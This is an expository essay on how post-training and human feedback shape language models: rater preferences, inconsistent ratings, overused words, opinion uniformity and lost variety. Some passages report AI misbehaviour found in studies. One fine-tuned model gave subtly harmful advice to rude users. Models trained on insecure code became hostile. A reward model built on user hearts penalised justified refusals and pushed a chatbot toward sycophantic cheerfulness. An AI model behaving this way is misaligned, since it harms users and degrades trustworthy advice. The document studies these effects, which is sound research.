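A program of 4,358 bits, about as much as 545 characters of plain text, raised the accuracy of the largest Olmo 3 base model on school mathematics problems to 72.2%. None of the three base models in the study reached 30% unaided. By this measure, adjusting only the last layer is an inefficient way to bring out a model's existing abilities, so Chen and colleagues' 58% may understate how much mathematics the base models had already learned. Some scores required programs of megabytes or even gigabytes.

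Lambert rejects the hypothesis in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), because post-training now does much more than set a style. He cites a model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed little except the post-training. He prefers an "elicitation theory", in which post-training draws performance out of the base model. That theory is compatible with the results of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who found that base models made strong performance possible and post-training made it much easier to reach.

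Their tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so they don't show how superficial a model's values are. Adapting those values could have large consequences even if it took very little information. The 26-character instruction "Always give two viewpoints" would change the answer to almost every moral question.

### Whether post-training can add values

In *The Persona Selection Model*, the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a base model learns to simulate many people and fictional characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On their account, training on a reply makes the assistant more like a character who would give it. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code become hostile, since someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. Their proposal would also explain why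 Claude, when asked why humans crave sugar, referred to "our ancestors". The researchers are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their proposal explains.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested what happens when the desired character is missing from the original training. They trained 3-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some, they inserted short comments into about a tenth of the documents. Another model wrote these comments in the first person, judging each document by a set of moral principles. The comments appeared throughout one model's original training, only near the end of another's, and never in the third's. All three models then received the same 300,000 SFT examples, which followed those principles.

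The model trained on the comments throughout chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 18 percentage points less often than the model never trained on them. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the other two models favoured learning and creativity. Raising the share of safety examples in SFT from 0 to 60% made little difference to the choices. Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training controls which character the assistant becomes but can't install values that the model didn't learn earlier.

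"Can't" is too strong, because the researchers used small models and no reinforcement learning, and inferred values from the probabilities of fixed answers. Bhatia and colleagues also found in *Value Drifts* that SFT can shift a model's stances quickly. But the two results may be compatible, because any large web corpus contains text from people on both sides of a question like immigration, and SFT would only have to make the model favor one side.

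*Story Imprinting* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the view that fine-tuning only selects among characters the base model has already learned. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 machine-written stories about people asking for and giving advice. In 100 of the stories, the adviser responded to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user turned rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. In another experiment, helpful characters abruptly started talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, and the model picked up this habit too. The base model is unlikely to have already learned a character like that, so fine-tuning can apparently also give a familiar character a new habit.

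The model adopted habits more often from helpful characters in the stories than from dismissive ones, and more often from characters at elite universities than from otherwise identical characters elsewhere. In one version of the university experiment, it also adopted moral beliefs more often from the characters at elite universities.

If real forum answers work like these stories, filtering for an assistant's style also selects the writers whose values the assistant is most likely to absorb. The man whose brother lost the house might then have little influence on the assistant's advice even if a developer put his answer back in the data.

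## What forum users reward and what paid raters reward

The makers of LIMA kept a Stack Exchange answer only if readers had voted it to the top, and preference tuning rewards whatever raters choose. If forum voters and paid raters like different replies, a developer who trains on one group's choices will get a different model from a developer who trains on the other's. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for such differences in seven widely used datasets. Each example consists of a prompt, two replies, and a record of which reply someone preferred. The researchers concentrate on five of the datasets:

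- Reddit, with pairs of comments under the same post, ranked by readers' votes
- LMArena, from a website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply
- HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from crowd workers to train a helpful and harmless assistant
- PRISM, in which people from many countries talked to 21 models and scored their replies
- Community Alignment, in which recruited raters chose among four replies that a model had written to express different values

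Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues report in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that they paid raters £9 an hour. Reddit voters and LMArena visitors are not paid.

### From two replies to a percentage

Movva and colleagues first removed questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding problems, because correctness might have decided which reply people preferred. They then turned each reply into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one reply's list from the other's. The resulting numbers capture how the two replies differ, but a person can't interpret them.

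To make the difference readable, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs it from 32 features. Only about four features can be active per pair on average, which pushes each feature towards one recognizable contrast, such as whether a reply uses emojis. The researchers gave a language model five pairs in which a feature was especially strong, and it described what set the replies apart. A second model applied that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers dropped the feature if the results didn't match the feature's actual values.

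The last step is a regression for each feature:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γx)

Here z is how much more strongly reply A shows the feature than reply B does, x is the difference in their word counts, and σ is the same function as in the reward model's loss. The coefficient β measures how well the feature predicts the choice after controlling for length. Without that control, a feature such as "gives examples" might seem to predict the choice only because replies with examples tend to be longer.

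Since β is hard to interpret, Movva and colleagues also report a change in win rate. They fit the regression again with z set to 1 if A shows the feature more and 0 if B does, and average over all pairs:

change in win rate = average of [σ(α + β + γx) − σ(α + γx)]

Which reply counts as A is random, so a change of +7 percentage points means that, of two equally long replies, the one with the feature wins about 53.5% of the time and the other 46.5%. A change of −31 means the reply with the feature wins only about 34.5% of the time.

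The features leave out part of what raters respond to. On average, predictions based on them achieved about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, but only 30% for HH-RLHF. The results also show only correlations with raters' choices, so a rater who often chose replies with slang may have done so for some other reason.

### What each group chose

| Dataset | Who chose | More likely to win | Less likely to win |
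|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Unpaid voters | Anecdotes or encouragement in place of guidance (+10), an unqualified answer (+8), slang (+7) | Brief replies without substance (−12) |
| LMArena | Unpaid visitors | Headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusals (−31), cautious, noncommittal wording (−21) |
| PRISM | Paid raters | A neutral, formal tone (+9) | Definite opinions (−8), declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14) |
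| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | A neutral tone without swearing (+14) | Engaging with violent or illegal requests (−14), deflecting the question (−14) |
| Community Alignment | Recruited raters | Concrete, practical suggestions (+36) | Emphasis on sustainability (−34) |

The forum user who says "Tell her before she signs the lease" and mentions his brother's house gives an unqualified answer and an anecdote, both of which tend to do well on Reddit. PRISM's paid raters tended to mark definite opinions down. But these preferences are slight. An unqualified answer beats an equally long qualified one about 54 times in 100 on Reddit, and a definite opinion wins about 46 times in 100 in PRISM, so plenty of people in each group evidently prefer the opposite.

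The short descriptions of features can also mislead. On Reddit, a feature described as general advice without personal anecdotes gained 7 points, but another that favoured anecdotes gained 10. In PRISM, one feature for an impersonal tone without first-person opinions gained 5 points, while a very similar one lost 8. Movva and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as a starting point and reading the actual replies.

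To compare the datasets more directly, the researchers chose 12 general features and had a language model look for them in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Reddit and LMArena again tended to differ from the other three. An informal tone did well on LMArena, while the largest effect in PRISM was a preference against it. Replies that stressed harms and negative consequences did well on Reddit but badly in Community Alignment. Replies that made flippant jokes instead of giving advice did well on both Reddit and LMArena, which fits the worry that led LIMA's makers to pick Reddit stories by hand.

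A model can learn these preferences. When the researchers trained a small reward model on LMArena's choices, it picked the right reply on a safety test 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 pairs where one reply most clearly refused and the other complied. The score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other tests.

### Preferences that the replies can't reveal

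Suppose a rater compares pairs of replies to the café question, and the two replies in each pair are equally tactful. Then z is zero for bluntness in every pair, so βz is zero whatever the value of β. A strong taste for bluntness and a strong dislike of it therefore fit the rater's choices equally well. The rater will choose based on something else, such as layout.

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences, the features on which a dataset's replies differ, from expressed preferences, the features that predict which reply people chose. Researchers can study measurable preferences before anyone rates the replies.

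PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the meaning of ratings depends on who or what wrote the replies. Both projects invited people to start conversations about their values. In PRISM, the replies came independently from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Asked about abortion, one model might give information while another declined. PRISM's ratings therefore reveal more about how people want a chatbot to handle abortion than about what they think of abortion. For Community Alignment, the researchers prompted a single model for four replies with diverse values, and these differed in content, such as whether they recommended cautious, traditional choices.

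A feature needs to vary in conversations where it is relevant, not just somewhere in the dataset. Community Alignment's raters seem to dislike sustainability intensely, yet 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that the model's responses mentioned the environment when users hadn't asked about it. One user wanted elegant outfits for a formal event and was told to rent or buy second-hand. The raters were probably rejecting an irrelevant answer, but a reward model could learn to penalize sustainability even when a user asks about it.

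The Reddit data has a similar gap, because people who don't want to answer a question on a forum usually don't post. The comments therefore contain few polite refusals for voters to reject, so the data can't show whether Reddit voters share the LMArena visitors' dislike of refusals.

### Whether payment explains the contrast

The 12-feature comparison separates Reddit and LMArena, whose raters are unpaid, from the datasets that used recruited raters. Payment may make people prudish and formal, but this split alone doesn't show that.

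The results on refusals don't support this. LMArena's visitors write the requests themselves, and someone who asks for an explicit story presumably wants one. Anthropic collected HH-RLHF to train an assistant to avoid harm, so its crowd workers had reason to reject a reply that helped with a crime. Paid raters didn't favor refusals in general. HH-RLHF's workers marked down deflection as strongly as engagement with violent or illegal requests. In PRISM, an informative answer gained 44 points over a refusal or a brief acknowledgment.

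People also wrote the replies in the Reddit dataset, unlike those in the other four. When a forum user says he kept quiet about his brother's restaurant, the story may be true and gives his advice some authority, but a chatbot that says the same thing has made it up. A person could therefore reward the anecdote on Reddit and reject it in PRISM while holding the same views about friendship and honesty. Slang and jokes may also seem natural from a stranger on a hobby forum but not from a company's product.

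LMArena and PRISM make a better comparison, because in both, people wrote their own prompts and judged replies from models. Kirk and colleagues deliberately didn't tell PRISM's raters what makes a good reply, so such instructions can't explain the raters' preference for neutral replies. But they did ask each person to have two conversations about values and two about something controversial, while LMArena's visitors could ask about anything. Many PRISM raters were therefore reading about religion or abortion, where people may want a calmer tone. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to keep replies to 50 words, which leaves little room for headings and lists. Payment could still have contributed to the difference, but so could the topics, the length limit, the choice of models, and the kinds of people who took part.

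Votes and ratings may also measure different reactions. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. They ranked each answer only against others to the same question, and used a language model to score a sample for logic, emotional appeal and memorable expression. Answers with more emotional appeal and more memorable expression tended to get more votes, while explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes. The researchers then showed 100 annotators pairs of answers, one real and one AI-generated. The AI's answer typically spelled out more of its reasoning. The annotators thought the real answer more human in 93.3% of the pairs, but preferred to endorse the AI's answer in 60.4%.

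So people asked to compare two answers may reward explicit reasoning that forum voters do not. But the forum voters had no chance to vote on the AI answers, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that asking both questions on the same screen may have influenced the annotators.

None of these studies had paid and unpaid people judge the same replies under the same instructions, so none of them isolates payment.

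### Whether raters hold the opinions they give

A rater's choice is weak evidence of their values if they had no opinion to begin with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make this point from sixty years of survey research in *Position*, a paper arguing that human feedback may not reflect genuine preferences. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that when interviewers repeated political questions months later, many people gave essentially random answers. An answer from someone with no opinion on the question is called a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

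A constructed preference is a judgment that someone forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. A rater who has never thought about the café question might favour a blunt reply if the man calls his friend's plan a gamble, and a gentle one if he calls it her dream. The choice is somewhat informative, because the rater is weighing real considerations, but it may not hold in another context.

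Ghafouri and colleagues tested for both in PRISM and in another dataset. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person had given the same model's identical reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors in the rating process, and one as a real but unsettled opinion. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

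These cases are weak evidence about moral opinions. Only four of the 44 concerned ethics or politics, and the researchers classified none of those four as non-attitudes. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, largely because their test was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, and they decided that nobody could about a greeting. PRISM's raters also saw up to four replies side by side at the start of a conversation, so a standard greeting might have scored 100 beside three failed replies and 10 beside three warmer ones. Kirk and colleagues warn that their scale makes an individual's scores noisier.

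### Different words for the same request

The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms*, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 people on the research platform Prolific to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts. The scale ran from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by a request for help with trafficking children. The raters judged requests rather than replies, and Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline requests.

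Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent and compared the two scores each rater gave.

| Subject of both prompts | Average scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

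Many raters scored the app differently when the wording changed, but their differences nearly cancelled out, so an average over 100 people would barely change. For the reactor, the wording moved the average by 15 points, and one rater scored the two prompts 100 and 0. Adding more raters wouldn't remove the 15-point gap.

However, the prompts may not be quite equivalent. One was about how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", while the other was about maximizing power output, which sounds more like an engineer's goal. One Goldman Sachs prompt was about executives in general, and the other was about the chief executive.

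In four other pairs, one prompt should have been worse, for example because it described cruelty to a cat more graphically. In 7.9% of these comparisons, a rater scored the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher. Ghafouri and colleagues take these scores as signs of non-attitudes, though they allow that the raters may have had unusual values.

### How many harm labels changed

To find out whether inconsistent raters affect the outcome, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted PluriHarms' prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, they calculated

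inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores for prompts about privacy, for example, varied as much as their scores for unrelated prompts. The more consistent half of the raters scored harm 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters and labelled a prompt harmful or harmless by majority, with 50 as the dividing line. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

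The detailed results suggest a smaller effect than the headline figure. Compared with using all raters, drawing only consistent raters changed the labels of 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts (11.3%), and drawing only inconsistent ones changed 11. The total is 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine both comparisons. Even 11.3% would matter to a developer who relies on five raters per prompt.

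The filter may not remove the right people. Li and colleagues built PluriHarms to include both mild and severe prompts, so a careful rater's scores should vary within a theme. Suppose one rater gives 15 to a parent's question about online safety and 95 to a request for ways to deceive children, while another gives the same prompts 85 and 95. If their scores vary equally across the whole dataset, the first rater will look less consistent on child harm, although that rater may have read the prompts more closely. Raters who judge mainly by topic would pass the filter, and they would tend to rate borderline prompts about alarming topics as more harmful.

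Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They can't observe what raters were thinking, and a non-attitude can look just like a very unstable constructed preference. Because the PRISM analysis began with inconsistent scores, it can't show how common non-attitudes are. One researcher decided which PluriHarms prompts were equivalent or worse, and there were only seven pairs. They also don't know whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model. They doubt that carelessness explains all the inconsistency, since it persisted among raters who passed attention checks. Raters' age, education, income and politics predicted little of the inconsistency.

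### Whether votes would pass the same tests

Researchers can't easily give Reddit's voters these tests. A user can't cast a second independent vote on the same comment, and the site publishes totals rather than each person's votes. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used datasets from recruited raters also rarely contain repeated items.

Votes have one advantage, because a reader with no opinion about the café can scroll past, while a paid rater has to enter a score to finish the task. Survey answers change a lot when people may say "I don't know", so votes plausibly include fewer responses from people with no real opinion than compulsory ratings do.

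But Zhang and colleagues point out that vote counts depend on timing and on how many people see an answer, and they treat votes as signs of engagement rather than direct measurements of preference. Two comments can also have different totals even if hardly anyone read both. Movva and colleagues kept a Reddit pair only if the winner had at least 10 upvotes and twice as many as the loser. This filter removes close contests, which may make Reddit's voters look more decisive than they are.

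Non-attitudes could also distort the comparison between datasets. Suppose a share s of raters have no opinion and choose at random, while a feature changes the win rate among the others by Δ. The change across all raters is then

observed change = (1 − s) × Δ

If half of the raters choose at random, a true change of 14 points is measured as 7. A weaker effect in one dataset may therefore mean that fewer of its raters had an opinion, not that those who did felt less strongly. But random choices can't reverse a preference, so they can't explain why raters favored an informal tone on LMArena and disfavored it in PRISM.

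### Users as unpaid raters

AI companies can also collect judgments from their own users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta, whose chatbot lets people mark a reply with a heart. They argue that expert annotators following guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week.

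Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, often to end a conversation warmly. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. The model sometimes penalized justified refusals, because users seldom reward a chatbot for refusing. Filtering the training data barely helped.

They then used this reward model, alongside others for helpfulness and safety, to train two versions of Meta's Llama 3. In a live test, the version with the lower weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and the other received 28% more. If the baseline rate was 0.1%, a 28% increase would raise it from 10 hearts per 10,000 messages to about 13. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell somewhat, and with too much weight on hearts, a model could start closing its messages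 with "Bye! Sending Love!"

This is further evidence that payment doesn't explain the differences. Reddit's voters and Meta's users are both unpaid, but the voters favoured replies that stressed negative consequences, while the users' heart reactions pushed the model towards cheerfulness. Voters judge advice given to a stranger, whereas Meta's users react to what the chatbot says to them. The man with the worrying friend might find "Tell her today" useful but unpleasant to read, and close the app without reacting. The training data would then show no heart for that reply, just as it would for one he thought was useless.

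Some companies ask users to compare replies instead. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows two answers to a question and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, observe that users are the best judges of replies to their own questions but have no incentive to choose carefully. The usual checks on paid raters don't work on users, because the company can't choose what users ask or require them to judge the same pair twice.

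Their solution is to take the two replies from different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's reply with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

½ + η(μ − ½)

η is 1 for a fully attentive person and 0 for someone who chooses at random, as in Liu and colleagues' model of paid raters. Suppose attentive users prefer the stronger model 70% of the time. A user who picks it 60% of the time then has an estimated η of 0.5, and the company can discard the choices of anyone whose estimate falls below a threshold. The company has to estimate μ separately, because an attentive user comparing two similar models can pick the stronger one as often as a careless user comparing two very different models.

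In the simplest version, Cai and Li assume μ is the same for everyone, although they suggest grouping users when it isn't. On questions of value, that assumption could remove people who chose carefully. If the stronger model is also the more tactful one, a user who reads every reply closely and prefers candour may pick it only half the time, and the formula would then put that user's attentiveness at zero.

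## Why models trained on few people's judgments sound alike

A company that discards raters with unusual tastes makes the remaining judgments more alike, and the model it trains on them may become more uniform too. The model can be uniform in its wording, using "delve" and "nuanced" whatever the subject, or in its opinions, taking the same side whenever a question divides people. It can also give almost the same reply each time someone asks the same question.

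A model can have one of these habits without the others. If it always told the man to warn his friend about the café, but gave a different reason and story each time, only its opinion would be uniform. Only its wording would be uniform if it called the situation "nuanced" each time but then gave blunt advice to one person and gentle advice to another. The habits may therefore have different causes, and a small group of raters might explain one but not the rest.

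### Favoured words

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared a small base model, Llama 3.2 3B, with the version that Meta had tuned to follow instructions, to find the words that post-training promotes. They gave both models the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. The tuned model used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and all but one of those significantly more often than the scientists had in the original second halves.

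Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters like such words. The tuned model wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from a list of keywords, and each version received a score:

score = sum over its words of (percentage increase in the word's use from base to tuned model) / 1000

Each use of "underscore" adds about 2.8 to an abstract's score, and each use of "nuanced" adds about 8.3. The researchers chose 30 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring versions of the same abstract, nearly equal in length. They recruited 400 people through Prolific, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in such regions. Participants chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

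Preference tuning can magnify a difference this small. A reward model trained on these choices would score the favoured version about log(52.4/47.6) = 0.096 higher. In theory, reinforcement learning then produces a model with

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability of reply y to prompt x before this stage, r is the reward, and β sets the penalty for drifting from the earlier model. Suppose the earlier model writes both versions equally often. With β = 1, the favoured version becomes 1.1 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.05, it becomes 6.8 times as likely and makes up 87% of the output. Juzek and Ward did not train a model on their participants' choices, so they didn't observe this increase.

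The preference itself is also less certain than it looks. The researchers excluded 187 of the 400 participants, mostly for failing attention checks. Their main statistical test treated the remaining 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20. A second analysis allowed for differences between people and between abstracts, but it tested whether the preference differed from zero, not from one half. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, a difference that chance could easily produce.

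"Nuanced" also fits the hypothesis badly. It had the largest increase of any word, yet participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced". Perhaps they associated the word with chatbots. Llama's tuned version had also gone through training steps other than preference tuning. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these steps is known to cause overuse of words, but SFT could teach a model to use "underscore" because the example replies contain it.

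According to a popular explanation, chatbots overuse "delve" because many raters live in African countries where the word is more common. Juzek and Ward's experiment can't test that claim, because they removed every version that contained "delve" or other notorious chatbot words and recruited nobody from Europe or North America, where raters might like the remaining words just as much. Their earlier work had not confirmed the claim either. Only one of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey was African.

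Juzek and Ward offer two other explanations. Almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots, and raters tend to be young, so models may have learned younger people's English from them. Or raters who skim an unfamiliar text may treat such words as a sign of quality. The experiment's attention checks and time limits would have removed many raters who skimmed, so it may have understated this effect. To test the claim about African English, a researcher could show the same pairs, including some with "delve", to raters in Nigeria and Britain.

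### Opinions in surveys

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded the probability that a model gave each option and compared it with the share of people who had chosen that option. For a question with N options in order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", the match is

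alignment = 1 − W/(N − 1)

where W is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how much probability has to move and how many options it has to cross. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy. A model that always supports it scores 0.6 with the first group and 0.4 with the second. A model split evenly scores 0.9 with both. Losing variety can therefore lower a model's match with everyone, including the people it agrees with.

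OpenAI's base model GPT-3 scored 0.772 for how closely it matched very conservative Americans and 0.768 for very liberal ones. A later model tuned with human feedback, text-davinci-003, scored 0.661 and 0.711, so it was relatively closer to liberals but matched both groups less well than GPT-3. On most questions it put more than 99% of its probability on one option. It also put more than 99% on approving of Joe Biden, which is far more uniform than the views of real Democrats.

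The opinions of OpenAI's tuned models were closest to those of liberal, educated and wealthy groups, which partly resemble InstructGPT's contractors. But Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that the models had absorbed the contractors' opinions, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or the workforce behind its commercial models. AI21's feedback-tuned model stayed close to the base models, so human feedback doesn't always shift a model's opinions in this way.

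Ziaei (2026) measured the variety of models' answers directly in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*. Various models received descriptions of real respondents to the World Values Survey and predicted each person's answers. One respondent was a 68-year-old Roman Catholic man from Australia who respects authority and is open to strangers. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means that the model's answers varied as much as people's. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.22. After SFT, the first step in turning it into an open model called Tulu 3, the ratio fell to 0.59, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. Among commercial models, GPT-4o scored 0.58, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.60 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.87.

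The wide spread of the base model's answers may not accurately reflect human disagreement, since random guesses would also vary a lot. Ziaei tested how well models imitate a described respondent, not which opinions they give when no respondent is described.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) treats a model's default opinions and its ability to adopt other perspectives separately. In its experiments, models were trained on the survey answers of a single group, such as atheists or very conservative Republicans. The base model was already not neutral, and this training made its default answers much more one-sided. The trained model also became worse at adopting other perspectives on request. Further training on recognition tasks raised that ability above the base model's level but did not change the default opinions. A model that always recommends tact may therefore still be able to argue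 for candour when asked.

### The same answer again

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar the replies' embeddings were. In 79% of cases, a model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Replies from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models gave identical mottos when asked for one about success and wealth.

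For comparison, Jiang and colleagues reported that replies to unrelated requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible replies to one request will share a subject and much of their vocabulary. They compared replies to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

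The original study also described two clusters of metaphors for time, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled replies from 43 of the original models, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so their replies might be repetitive too. Neither study compares the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies, but suspected that chatbots had written most of the submissions.

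Raters could cause this repetition if they prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias and write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

The first term is how good the reply really is. The second measures how typical it is, using the probability a base model gives it, and α is the weight raters put on typicality. The last term is noise. To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of replies that people had rated equally correct and checked whether the more typical reply was rated more helpful. They found α to be 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. A reply that was one standard deviation more typical had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful.

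However, typical text may simply be clearer, and two equally correct replies aren't always equally good. In four other preference datasets, the preferred reply was the more typical one 54% to 62% of the time, but in one of them GPT-4 judged the replies instead of people.

Putting this reward into the earlier formula for π* gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

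If α is positive, γ is greater than 1, so replies that were already common become more common and rare ones become rarer. Suppose a base model has two equally good answers to the café question, and gives the gentle one 60% of the time and the blunt one 40%. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7 and the gentle answer's share rises to 94%.

This calculation overstates the effect for long replies, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For two 100-token answers, the equivalent α is 0.0057, so γ is only 1.057 and the gentle answer's share rises from 60% to 61%. The data support the claim that raters tend to prefer typical text, but don't show that this preference explains most of the lost variety.

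Models can still produce much of the variety after training. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly asked a model for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", they got several in which a woman named Elara vanished and left her side of the bed cold. When they asked for several stories at once, along with the probability of each, one was about a friend who emailed to say he was moving to Patagonia, and another was about the last star going out.

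### Rival causes

Zhang and colleagues also measured variety in the poems that Tulu 3 wrote at different stages of training. Ziaei tested the same family of models, so we can compare the two kinds of variety.

| Stage | Variety among poems | Spread of survey answers relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% | 1.22 |
| After SFT | 20.8% | 0.59 |
| After preference tuning | 10.8% | 0.64 |

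Most of the loss of variety came during SFT, before preference tuning began, so raters' preferences can't directly explain it. Preference tuning then halved the variety of the poems but slightly increased the spread of the survey answers, so whatever makes a model repeat its poems doesn't necessarily narrow its opinions. Other models may behave differently. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some model families lose the most variety during SFT and others during preference tuning, and that some models are too varied for the task.

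A small group of contractors can leave its habits in a dataset, as one prolific writer did in OpenBookQA. But if each company's small team were the main cause of repetitive replies, we would expect each company's models to be repetitive in their own way. Models from different companies give similar replies, which suggests a shared cause. The companies may use the same contractors, since data vendors serve several clients, or different contractors may all prefer familiar text.

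Shared guidelines are another possible cause, since most companies want a polite and balanced assistant. They could explain the loss during SFT, but none of these studies varied the guidelines while keeping everything else the same.

The training method also contributes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that models can exaggerate an imbalance of opinions in their training data, and that the extent depends on the method. Training can also make a model favour one option even when raters have no obvious reason to prefer it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for an even choice among options, tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases, the model's scores made its top option over a million times as likely as an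 alternative. SFT may also narrow a model's replies, because the model usually sees only one reply to each prompt and may learn to treat it as the only acceptable one.

Machine-written training data could explain both the repetition and the similarity between companies' models, because a model trained on another model's replies will copy the phrases that appear most often in them. Filtering that data can reduce variety further. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), a simple statistical model repeatedly learned from selected samples of its own output. A minority group of numerical values disappeared completely or almost completely when new samples replaced the old data, but only shrank when the old data was kept. Because the experiment used numbers drawn from simple distributions rather than opinions or sentences, it shows one way variety can disappear, but not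 how much chatbots have lost this way. Jiang and colleagues consider shared data and machine-written text possible causes of the similarity they found, but didn't test either.

Overall, the evidence that a small workforce is the main cause is weak. It is strongest for wording, where a direct experiment found a slight preference that may be due to chance. The loss of variety during SFT suggests that the example replies and the way models learn from them are a more likely cause.

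### Consistency and wider pools

A company may want its assistant to sound the same every time so that customers know what to expect and two people who ask the same medical question get equally careful answers. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* suggests that alignment training may cause much of the uniformity, but notes that uniformity can help, for example when models consistently write efficient code. These benefits are a good reason for a consistent tone, and for consistent answers where one answer is clearly better, but a weaker reason for giving everyone the same advice about a friend's café. Each person sees only one reply and may find it excellent, even though the model tells thousands of people in different friendships to wait for the right moment.

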